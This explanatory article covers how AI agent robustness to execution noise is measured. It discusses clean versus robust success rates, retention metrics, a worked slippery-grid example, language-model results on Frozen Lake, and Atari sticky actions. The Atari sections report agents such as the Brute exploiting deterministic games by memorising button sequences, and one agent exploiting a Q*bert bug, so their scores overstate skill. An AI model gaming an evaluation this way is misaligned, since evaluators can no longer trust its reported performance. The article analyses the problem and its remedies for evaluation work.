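# Agent success under execution noise: why clean test scores can hide fragility, and how robust success is measured

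## What clean success and robust success measure

Researchers usually rate an AI agent by its success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. In most of these tests, every action takes effect exactly as chosen, and every attempt starts from a standard position. Outside the test, a gripper can stop short of the cup, a tap on a phone screen can do nothing, or a request to a server can time out. How often an agent still succeeds under those conditions is a separate quantity, and the ordinary success rate is a poor guide to it.

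*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each solved 95.00% of the undisturbed episodes. With disturbances added, GR00T-N1.7 solved 57.38% and AVA-VLA 49.67%, so two models with the same score on the usual test differed by 7.71 percentage points. This gap does not measure execution errors alone, because only three of the 22 kinds of disturbance altered the robot's commands. The others affected the cameras, the instruction, the arm's position readings or the scene.

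### Agents, episodes and success checks

An *agent* is the whole decision-making system under test. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a test of software that directs small teams of robots, uses the word this way, so its agent may be a single language model or several models with a planner and a memory attached. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts, such as where the arm and the cups are, or which app is open and what it has saved. An *action* is one move, such as a motor command, a tap or a call to a piece of software. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. For many agents that rule involves chance, so the policy assigns each possible action a probability.

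An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit. A *success check*, usually a short program, inspects the result and returns yes or no. Chen and colleagues kept the goals and the success check the same in every disturbed episode. Otherwise, the clean and robust success rates would not be comparable.

An *open-loop* agent follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens, like a boiler on a timer that runs for two hours on warm and cold days alike. A *closed-loop* agent chooses each action from what it observes, as a thermostat does. Only a closed-loop agent can correct an error, and to do so it must observe the error and have a policy that does something useful in the unfamiliar state. It may never have learned such a policy. Many robot models fall between the two types because they issue commands in short batches and observe again only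 after each batch.

### Success as a function of noise

Let ε be the strength of the noise, for example the probability that any one action goes wrong, and let p(ε) be the probability that the agent solves an episode at that strength. p(ε) is an average over the test's starting states, the random draws of the noise, and any random choices the agent makes. *Clean success* is p(0), the probability of success without noise, and *robust success* is p(ε) at a stated ε above zero.

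These probabilities must be estimated from counts, such as the 190 successes in 200 clean episodes behind each of the two tied robot scores. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

Interpreting the noise rate ε requires knowing whether it applies to each tool call or each episode. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to train language-model agents whose software tools sometimes fail, sets it per tool call. At a rate of 0.25, about three quarters of the episodes contain at least one fault, so reading ε as the share of episodes with faults would understate that share by a factor of about three. Independent faults would produce roughly the same share in episodes with five calls, since 1 − 0.75⁵ is 0.76.

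Some benchmarks also combine results from several disturbance strengths into one score. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) defines robust success on one family of disturbances as the unweighted average of the success rates on its light, medium and heavy versions, and the overall score as the average over four such families. A robust success rate therefore depends on the mixture of disturbances tested, and rates from papers with different mixtures are not comparable.

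### Why the clean score leaves the rest open

In a clean episode, the agent reaches only the states that its own undisturbed actions lead to. Errors push it into other states, and how it behaves there does not affect the clean success rate, p(0).

Suppose two agents attempt a task of 20 actions with no step limit, and each action fails independently with probability ε. Agent A replays a fixed sequence, so it succeeds only if every action works. Its success probability is p(ε) = (1 − ε)²⁰, which is 36% at ε = 0.05. Agent B checks the result of each action and repairs nine errors out of ten, but fails 5% of episodes for unrelated reasons. Its success probability is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1ε)²⁰, or 86% at the same ε. A leads by five points on the clean test but trails by fifty at ε = 0.05. The ranking reverses at an error rate of about 0.3% per action, and a test at a single error rate cannot show where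 that happens.

Real rankings change in the same way. CogACT, another of the robot models that Chen and colleagues tested, had a slightly lower clean success rate than AVA-VLA (94.00% against 95.00%) but a higher one under disturbance (58.33% against 49.67%). In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal among ten language-model agents doing professional office tasks. They corrupted the agents' inputs (including the user's request, written procedures, notes from earlier in the work and tool descriptions) but not their actions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, seventh of the ten. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied at 64.0 on the clean tasks, then fell to 54.1 and 36.4.

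These clean scores come from only 25 tasks, so the order among the top few could easily be due to chance. A fall of 41 points is much harder to explain by bad luck on one or two tasks.

### Drop, retention ratio and conditional retention

There are several ways to express the loss as a single number, and they can disagree. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks twice each, once cleanly and once with noise, and obtains these invented counts:

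| | Solved with noise | Failed with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved cleanly** | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| **Failed cleanly** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *robustness drop* is clean success minus robust success, p(0) − p(ε). Here it is 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points. (Chen and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their drops carry a minus sign.)

The *retention ratio* is p(ε) / p(0), here 60/80, or 75%. It can exceed 100%, either by chance in a small sample or because noise occasionally helps. For example, a stray action may knock an agent out of a loop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio at 100%, so that such gains do not count as extra robustness.

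*Conditional retention* uses only the tasks that the agent solved cleanly, and is the share of these that it also solved with noise. Here it is 54/80, or 67.5%. Bernat and colleagues, who call it Conditional Robustness, write it as

CR = Σ 1[clean = 1 and perturbed = 1] / Σ 1[clean = 1],

where both sums run over the paired episodes, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

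The retention ratio (75%) is higher than conditional retention (67.5%) only because of the six tasks that the agent failed in the clean run but solved with noise. These tasks offset six of the 26 losses in the retention ratio, but conditional retention excludes them. Conditional retention therefore can't exceed the uncapped retention ratio when both are computed from the same pairs. It also requires paired results, while the drop and the retention ratio require only the two totals.

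All of these figures can mislead when clean success is low. An agent that solves 10% of clean episodes can drop by at most 10 points, however fragile it is. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, encountered this problem when testing agents that operate Android phones. Of the six agents they tested from the GUI-Owl family, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B had the smallest drop, 13.36 points, but it solved only 43.10% of tasks cleanly and 29.74% with disturbances. GUI-Owl-7B dropped by 15.51 points, yet still solved 48.28% of the disturbed tasks. Its retention ratio was also higher, at 76% against 69%. Liu and colleagues warn that a low clean rate leaves little room for a drop.

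Xu and colleagues report the loss as a percentage of the clean score for this reason, but the percentage can still make a weaker agent look better. In their office tasks, Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0, keeping 97.5% of its score, the best ratio of the ten, while Hunyuan-3-High kept about 85%. Hunyuan-3-High still scored 15 points higher than Kimi-K3 under disturbance, and the score under disturbance is probably what matters to anyone who needs the work done.

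Conditional retention has a similar weakness. An agent that solves two tasks out of 100 without noise, and the same two with noise, has a conditional retention of 100%. Because the denominator is the number of tasks each agent solves without noise, it varies between agents, and Bernat and colleagues require the figure to be read together with the success rate. It is safest to report p(0) and p(ε) first, then any measure of loss.

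### Execution noise and other kinds of disturbance

*Execution noise* is any difference between the action an agent chose and the action that takes effect. Observation noise leaves the action alone and corrupts the information that reaches the agent. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a toolkit for testing agents in simulation, build a separate module for each of these, and a further one for changes to the world itself, such as different friction or a heavier robot. Liu and colleagues write the same division in two lines:

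s′ ∼ T̃(s, φᴬ(a)) and õ′ = φˢ(s′).

The agent chooses action a in state s. The function φᴬ introduces execution noise by turning a into what actually takes effect. T̃ then produces the next state s′, which may include an unexpected pop-up. Finally, φˢ turns s′ into the observation õ′, adding observation noise, and the agent uses õ′ to choose its next action.

Where noise enters the system can matter more than how much noise there is. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, added random errors to the hand position that a robot arm reports to its policy. Average success across eight models was 0.931 with these errors and 0.932 without them. They then tested one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, with the same kind of error in the controller that moves the arm, so that the arm went to the wrong place. With errors of 2 cm, its success fell from 0.960 to 0.470. Cui and colleagues' explanation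 is that the models locate the arm mainly through the camera and hardly use the reported position.

Observation noise can be harmful. In LIBERO-MOR, errors in the reported hand position were among the most damaging disturbances, and the seven models kept on average only 39.10% of their clean success. Position errors reached 5 cm in both benchmarks, but rotation errors reached 15 degrees in LIBERO-MOR and only 8 degrees in the other, which may partly explain the conflicting results.

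With software tools, the two kinds of noise are easy to confuse because both can produce the same error message. If a request fails before it reaches the database, nothing has changed, and the agent should try again. *Luck Is Not Skill* also includes a fault in which the database applies the change and then reports a timeout. Because the execution succeeded and only the report is false, an agent that repeats the request may make the change twice. In MAGMA-Bench, the failures are physical. After a failed grasp, the object is still on the table, so the agent has to deal with a changed course of events, not just a misleading message.

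Language models normally pick their words by a weighted random draw, so two runs of the same task can differ even when nothing has gone wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies this randomness in the agent, along with variation from the computer environment. An agent that solves eight tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other two has p(0) = 80%, and so does an agent that solves each of the ten with probability 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

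Neither score involves any noise from outside. The second agent would also lose some of its clean successes on an undisturbed rerun, which an evaluator could mistake for an effect of noise. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise treats consistency over repeated runs, tolerance of reworded instructions and tolerance of infrastructure faults as separate dimensions. (Its symbol ε stands for the rewording, and its λ for the faults.)

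A deliberate attack differs from all of these because an adversary chooses the disturbance to make the agent fail. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Random slips at the same rate are much milder. On a wide path, most slips add only a step or two, whereas an adversary can choose the one move that leads over the edge. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their reliability measurements, and p(ε) gives no guarantee against attacks because it is an average over random draws.

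*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter measure than average success, called worst-case success, which counts a task as solved only if the agent solves it under every disturbance in the test. If an agent faces ten disturbances on each task and always fails exactly one, its average success is 90% and its worst-case success is zero.

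## A worked example: three agents with perfect clean scores on a slippery grid

Robust success can be calculated exactly on a small grid, so the comparison has no sampling error. In this example, an agent moves one square per turn towards a goal along one of two routes.

The *lane* is straight and 10 moves long. A wall runs along one side and a drop along the other, and going over the drop ends the episode in failure. The *corridor* is 16 moves long and has three bends. Walls line both sides, one-way gates stop the agent from moving back, and it has 20 turns to reach the goal, four more than it needs. (The lane has no turn limit, though a limit of 20 would barely affect an agent that keeps moving forward.)

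Three agents attempt these routes. The lane agent moves forward every turn. The corridor agent is closed-loop and always chooses the direction that continues the route from its current square. The replay agent is open-loop and performs a memorised sequence of 16 moves in the same corridor. All three have a clean success rate of 100%.

### Success when moves slip

An *action slip* replaces the chosen move with a different one. Here, each move has probability ε of slipping sideways, with left and right of the intended direction equally likely. A slip into a wall wastes the turn, and a slip into the drop ends the episode. Slips on different turns are independent.

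Let q be the probability that the lane agent gets from one square to the next without falling. On any turn it advances with probability 1 − ε, falls with probability ε/2, or hits the wall with probability ε/2. After hitting the wall it stands where it stood before, and its chance is q again. So

q = (1 − ε) + (ε/2)q, which gives q = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2).

The agent must do this ten times, so its success probability is [(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2)]¹⁰.

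In the corridor, a slip costs one turn and nothing else. (At a bend, one of the sideways directions points back the way the agent came, but a gate blocks it.) The corridor agent therefore succeeds if at most 4 of 20 turns slip, which has probability

Σ C(20, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k turns slip.

The replay agent has exactly 16 moves for 16 squares, so one wasted turn leaves it short. Its success probability is (1 − ε)¹⁶.

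| Slip probability ε | Lane agent | Corridor agent | Replay agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | over 99.99% | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 58.2% | 95.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | 30.8% | 63.0% | 2.8% |

When slips are rare, the lane agent's failure rate is roughly 5ε, because a single slip in the wrong direction is enough to make it fail. The replay agent's failure rate is roughly 16ε. The corridor agent fails only after five slips, so its failure rate is proportional to ε⁵. At ε = 0.01, it fails about once in 730,000 episodes.

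The corridor agent loses its advantage at high noise levels because it runs out of spare turns. Above a slip probability of about 0.39, the lane agent is ahead again, but both agents succeed in fewer than 7% of episodes.

### Sticky actions reverse the order

A *sticky action* repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers introduced sticky actions for Atari games, where agents could win by memorising a sequence of moves. Suppose each move after the first sticks with probability 0.25.

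The lane agent still scores 100%. It always moves forward, so replacing its move with the previous one changes nothing.

For the corridor agent, sticking matters only at the three bends, where the old direction points into a wall. The agent loses a turn there and tries again. It can lose four turns in all, so it succeeds if at least three of its first seven attempts to turn a corner would work:

1 − (0.25⁷ + 7 × 0.75 × 0.25⁶ + 21 × 0.75² × 0.25⁵) = 98.7%.

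The replay agent needs all three turns to work at the first attempt, so it succeeds with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%.

So the lane agent beats the corridor agent by 1.3 points when actions stick and loses to it by 37.5 points when one move in ten slips. It makes little sense to call either agent the more robust one without stating the disturbance. (An adversary who could choose when moves slip would need one slip to defeat the lane agent and five to defeat the corridor agent.)

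### Safety margin and feedback

The lane agent is fragile because its route has no safety margin. Better observation would not help it as long as it keeps choosing "forward". An agent that pressed forward blindly until it arrived or fell would also score 58.2% at ε = 0.1.

The cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) is a well-known earlier example of this kind of failure. An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide, with a cliff between the start and the goal. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. While learning, the agent explores by making a random move about one turn in ten.

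Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods. Q-learning values each move as if the agent will play perfectly afterwards, and it learns the shortest path, along the edge of a cliff. Sarsa values each move according to how the agent really behaves, including its random moves, and it learns a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning's path is better if the random moves stop. While they continue, its agent keeps falling off, and Sarsa collects more reward. The random moves have the same effect as execution noise, and the path along the edge would score higher in a clean test.

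The corridor agent's margin is its four spare turns. At ε = 0.1, shortening its limit from 20 turns to 19, 18 and 17 lowers its success from 95.7% to 88.5%, 73.4% and 48.2%. With a limit of 16, it scores 18.5%, the same as the replay agent, because it can detect every slip but has no spare turn to correct one.

A better recording could use the spare turns without any feedback. Suppose each of the corridor's four straight stretches is four moves long, and the agent replays five moves for each. The extra move makes up for one slip, and if nothing slips, it presses harmlessly against the wall at the end of the stretch. At ε = 0.1, this agent reaches the goal at least 71% of the time, so most of the gap between 18.5% and 95.7% comes from using the spare turns at all, and the rest from using them where the slips occurred.

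### Unfamiliar squares

The corridor also makes recovery easier because a slip leaves the agent on a square it has already practised. Many real errors leave an agent in an unfamiliar situation, such as on the wrong screen of an app or facing a cup lying on its side.

Suppose every slip in the corridor pushes the agent into a side pocket, one move off the route. Slips inside a pocket only waste a turn, and the limit is still 20 turns. At ε = 0.1, an agent that can get out of the pockets reaches the goal in 68.6% of episodes. An agent that gets stuck in them succeeds only if it never slips, which happens in 18.5% of episodes. Both agents are closed-loop, and both score 100% on the clean test because they never enter a pocket without slipping.

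*Imitation learning*, which trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions, is especially prone to this failure. The recordings show mostly what the expert does on a good path, and seldom how to get back to one. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad the consequences can be. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let η be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

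J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²η,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode.

The square appears because longer episodes make mistakes more likely and give each early mistake more steps to affect. Suppose a learner errs in 1% of familiar states, never recovers, and receives a penalty of 1 for the mistake and for every later step. Its expected total penalty is about 0.53 over 10 steps and about 1.97 over 20 steps, nearly four times as much.

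This is a worst-case upper limit, and a learner that recovers from its mistakes does much better. The limit applies to the total penalty over all steps, such as the time a car spends off the road. The probability of making at least one mistake grows no faster than Tη, so the result doesn't imply that failure rates grow with the square of episode length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTη′, plus a constant. Here η′ is the best available policy's error rate on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

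The extra cost then grows in proportion to T if u stays small as episodes get longer. In the pockets, u is only about two turns, one for the slip and one for the way back. On the lane, one wrong move can lose the rest of the episode, so u grows with T and the extra cost again grows with the square of T. DAgger also needs an expert who can label the states the learner visits and a model that can learn those labels.

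The DAgger training rounds also need to include execution noise. If the corridor learner already makes no mistakes of its own, rounds without slips will never take it into a pocket, and the expert will never show it the way out.

### Language models on slippery ice

Researchers have tested language models on Frozen Lake, a game much like the grid above. An agent crosses a square grid of ice from one corner to the opposite corner, avoiding holes, and its moves can slip sideways. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used the game to test Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text.

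On ice that never slips, Jev chose a correct first move in 83.8% of 500 positions. On slippery ice, it chose an optimal move in only 32.0% of the same positions, about as often as a simple program that plans as if the ice never slips (31.2%).

Across 500 full episodes on slippery ice, Jev reached the goal 13.4% of the time, compared with 6.6% for random moves and 74.8% for the best possible policy. Because even the best policy fails in about a quarter of episodes, measuring an agent against 100% overstates how badly it plays. The best possible score is the fairer comparison.

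Of Jev's 4,354 moves in these episodes, all but two went right or down, towards the goal. At 51% of its decisions, an optimal move went left or up, typically along a wall so that no slip could end in a hole. Similarly, an agent in the lane that keeps pressing against the wall can slip only forwards or backwards, never over the drop. If there is a wall behind the starting square and no time limit, this agent always arrives, but it takes 1,100 turns on average at ε = 0.1. It would score zero on a clean test, because without slips it never moves.

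Telling Jev that moves can slip and that it should prefer safe ones raised its share of optimal moves only slightly, to 37.0%. When the options listed the squares where each move could land, with the probabilities, the share rose to 62.4%. Deußer and colleagues conclude that Jev can choose between stated outcomes but fails to work them out from the rules. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, reached the goal in 9.4% and 4.2% of episodes, but they had to answer without reasoning first. Deußer and colleagues expect reasoning would raise their scores.

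### Exact probabilities for a language model's policy

These success rates are estimates from 500 episodes. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, compute such probabilities without playing any episodes. They ask the language model for its move in the starting state, add every state the move can lead to, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of an outcome from the complete map of states and transitions. This method is called *probabilistic model checking*. For a grid, it amounts to solving one equation per square, like the equation for q above.

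The method needs a full mathematical description of the world, and the agent must choose its move from the current state alone. Gross and colleagues also fix the random seeds so that the model always gives the same answer in the same state. The method can be slow, taking more than four hours with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, on a Frozen Lake map with 16 squares.

On that map, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, so they reached the goal at most 4% of the time. The probability of falling in was 0.18 for an agent that had learned the game by trial and error.

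*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that model checking can also find the highest success probability that any policy could achieve. Solving the equations for this map gives 14/17, or about 82%. An optimal policy therefore falls with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, which matches the trained agent's risk.

Mistral 7B, the fifth language model, never fell in. But its policy could reach only four squares, and the goal is six moves from the start. Mistral probably always chose "up". An agent that does this from the starting corner drifts along the top row forever, which gives exactly the four squares and ten transitions that Gross and colleagues report. Its probabilities of failure and success are both zero, so ranking agents only by accidents can put an agent that never reaches the goal first.

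All five models were small and ran on one ordinary computer, and newer or larger ones may do much better. Gross and colleagues did not test the models on ice without slips, so it is unclear how much of their failure comes from slipping.

### A kitchen where cuts come undone

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) directly compared the same tasks with and without a disturbance in *Robotouille*, a simulated kitchen where language models prepare sandwiches, burgers and soup. They tested GPT-4o, now an old model, in a closed loop where it reasoned briefly before each action. In the disturbed version, a cut ingredient could become uncut again, once per episode, with a stated chance of 33%.

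On the six tasks that involve cutting, the success rates were 80%, 80%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 20% without the disturbance, and 10%, 20%, 0%, 10%, 10% and 0% with it. The average fell from 46.7% to 8.3%, a drop of 38 percentage points and a retention ratio of 18%. The totals printed in the paper, 56% and 1%, do not match its own rows.

The simulator probably applies the 33% chance of a reversal repeatedly until one occurs, so almost every episode contains one. The 33% can't be the share of episodes with a reversal, because the undisturbed two thirds alone would then have kept average success at about 31%.

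Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o succeeded when the ingredient became uncut immediately, because it could just keep cutting. A later reversal required a step back that never occurs in a normal run, much like the move out of a side pocket. GPT-4o had the information it needed, since it received a fresh description of the kitchen before each action.

### Many disturbances at once

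*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines failed moves with many other difficulties in a game called WildGrid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In each episode, up to 20% of what it sees is wrong and up to 10% of its moves fail. Hazards spread, and some squares stay hidden until the agent uses energy to reveal them. Conditions such as the reliability of moves can shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps, and the agent's abilities change at step 100.

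Each of five models played 50 episodes per grid size. These are the success rates:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 beat the smaller GPT-5 mini by 18 points on the middle grid but trailed it by 4 on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable because each model's strategy suits some conditions better than others. They may be right, but 50 episodes are too few to establish it. A score of 40% on 50 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%, wide enough to explain most of the changes in rank among the top four. Qwen3, which ran without its reasoning mode, is clearly behind.

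Longer episodes also contain more disturbances, so a slow agent faces a harder test than a quick one at the same nominal settings. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's successful episodes took 23 steps on average, so many ended before the first shift in conditions. GPT-5.2's successful episodes on the largest grid took 85 steps and typically went through several shifts and a forced move.

To separate the causes, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned off all the disturbances but one and varied its strength. Some models seemed to improve as conditions got worse. GPT-5.2, for example, won nearly every episode when the game moved it every 10 steps. This could be a real effect, since a forced move can carry an agent out of a dead end. It could also be chance, because each result comes from five episodes, and an agent that wins half its episodes will win five in a row about once in 32 tries.

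The main results do not include a clean run of the same games, so they can't be used to calculate a robustness drop. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also did not vary failed moves separately from other problems. They fitted a statistical model that predicts wins and losses from nine features of each game, including the rate of failed moves, but it was right only about 60% of the time. Predicting a loss every time would have been right in 63.5% of the main episodes for the four stronger models. WildGrid shows that current models struggle when many things go wrong together, but it does not show how much of that difficulty comes from failed actions.

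## Atari agents that memorised a winning sequence

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets AI agents play dozens of games made for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. It became a standard test for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, here the points it scores. The original ALE started every game in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. An agent could therefore find one good sequence of presses and replay it without looking at the screen, like the replay agent on the grid.

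Human players could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the console had no source of random numbers. Programmers commonly used a formula that produces a random-looking series from a fixed starting value, and advanced the series once per frame, even on the title screen. People press start at slightly different moments, so they get different games, while an agent that always starts on the same frame gets the same "random" events.

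### How the Brute works

The *Brute* is an algorithm designed to exploit this predictability. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015) introduced it, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full.

The Brute stores its past games as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the screen and points that followed it. Each node therefore represents the complete history of a game up to that point. Two histories that end on identical screens are separate nodes, and the Brute does not apply anything it learns at one to the other.

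The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the root, it takes the action with the highest known value at each node.
2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, which may lead to a history it has never seen. It has no values to compare there, so it presses buttons at random until the game ends.
3. It then works back from the last action to the first and updates the value of each.
4. It starts the next game with the updated values.

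The value of an action is the points it earned plus the value of the best known action after it:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b), taken over all actions b.

Here h is the history, a is the action, r is the points earned and h′ is the resulting history. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the Brute ranks any action it has tried above them.

Suppose the first game earns 200 points. In the second, the Brute repeats the same presses until the 300th, then deviates and finishes with 260. The third game follows the 260-point sequence. If a later deviation earns only 150, the Brute returns to the 260-point sequence. One trial of each branch is enough because the same presses always earn the same points.

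Machado and colleagues report that in the 2015 tests this crude method beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues' remedy was a small amount of execution noise. They wanted it to expose memorisation without making the games harder for other agents, and to require no change to the games themselves. Under their rule, the emulator (the program that imitates the console) sometimes repeats the action it last executed. If aₜ is the action that the agent chooses at frame t, and Aₜ is the action that the emulator executes, then

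Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

The *stickiness*, ς, is usually 0.25.

At every frame, the emulator randomly decides whether to repeat the previous action, so after the agent changes its action, the old one continues for exactly k more frames with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two probabilities.) The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. People cannot time their presses to the exact frame either, so *First return, then explore* (2020) argues that agents should still be able to reach scores comparable to a human's.

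Even a delay this short can ruin the Brute's run. If the delay changes the screen at all, the game enters a history that the Brute may never have seen, in which case it presses buttons at random from then on. A sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running without any delay.

### Five games with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents. One, DQN (Deep Q-Network), uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The other uses Sarsa, the method from the cliff-walking example, with hand-designed visual features. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and its result is its average score over the last 100 training episodes. The figures below are averages over 24 training runs for the Brute and Sarsa, and over five for DQN, which needed more computation.

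| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, exact | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

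In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN when actions executed exactly. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 4% of its original value in Asterix and 10% in Space Invaders, while DQN's fell to 89% in Asterix and rose slightly in Space Invaders. In the other three games, the Brute came last even without noise, so its clean scores there would not have been misleading.

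The points the Brute kept probably came from random play. Mnih and colleagues, who introduced DQN, found that an agent pressing buttons at random scored 210 points in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, though under slightly different settings.

Sticky actions also lowered Sarsa's scores, by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 runs in each condition, these drops are very unlikely to be due to chance, although Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as the only one of the three that sticky actions substantially affected. DQN's small gains are well within the variation between its runs.

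All these figures are game scores during training, not success rates, so the Brute's 96% loss in Asterix does not mean that it failed 96% of episodes. The agents in the sticky condition trained with sticky actions from the beginning. The experiment therefore shows which learning methods can cope with noise, but not how agents trained without noise perform when it is first introduced.

### A memorising agent meets noise for the first time

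Hausknecht and Stone had already run that second kind of test with two agents on 61 games. Both agents' neural networks came from simulated evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-scoring networks. One agent had evolved in games without noise and had memorised sequences of actions. The other had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step.

The memorising agent scored higher without noise, but random actions on 0.5% of frames, about one every three seconds, were enough to derail it. Occasional repeats of its last action hurt it just as much. These repeats barely affected the other agent, even though it had evolved with random actions rather than repeats.

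Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each setting only once and combined the scores from all 61 games into one distribution, so their results are good evidence of an overall pattern but not of what happens in any particular game.

Hausknecht and Stone also made the agents wait a random number of frames, up to 499, before playing. The wait changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where the agent scored zero either way. The wait also considerably lowered the other agent's scores, and Hausknecht and Stone thought it might be too harsh a test.

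### Why random starts leave room for memorising

Many researchers began each test episode with a random number of *no-ops* (actions that do nothing), typically up to 30, so that the agent took control at a different moment each time. This creates at most 31 starting states, and the game is fully predictable from each one. An agent that trains with these starts can memorise 31 sequences instead of one and use the opening screens to pick the right one.

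Machado and colleagues point out that methods like Brute therefore still do well with random starts. Hausknecht and Stone's agent did badly because it had memorised a sequence for only one start.

*Human starts* begin games from states in recordings of people playing. The agent faces more varied situations, but the game is again predictable from each one. The scores also depend on which states the researcher picks. For instance, an agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it starts near the end.

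With either method, the agent fully controls its actions once it starts playing, so in Q\*bert it can still exploit a bug with a perfectly timed series of moves.

### Why random actions are harsher than repeated ones

Replacing actions with random ones is also dangerous in Q\*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. A random action can send the character over the edge when the agent would never have chosen that move, and the agent can't prevent it.

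A sticky action can only repeat what the emulator last executed, so the agent has some control over the risk. While the character is still in the air, the agent can switch to a no-op. The old hop then continues only for as long as every new frame sticks, which has a probability of 25% for one frame and 0.4% for four. (Sticky actions can be even gentler, as on the straight lane of the grid, where they did no harm at all.)

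Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay, during which the emulator continues the old action even if the agent has chosen a new one. The delay would make a fall more likely.

OpenAI's Gym, a widely used library of test environments, instead made each action last for a random number of frames. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) notes that the result is very similar to sticky actions, except that Gym limits the number of repeats. Machado and colleagues list three drawbacks of Gym's method. The agent cannot react to anything until its current action ends, and each new action takes effect at once, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. The method also complicates *discounting*, which gives points less weight the later they arrive, because the discount per action then varies randomly with the action's length.

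### Sticky actions in later research

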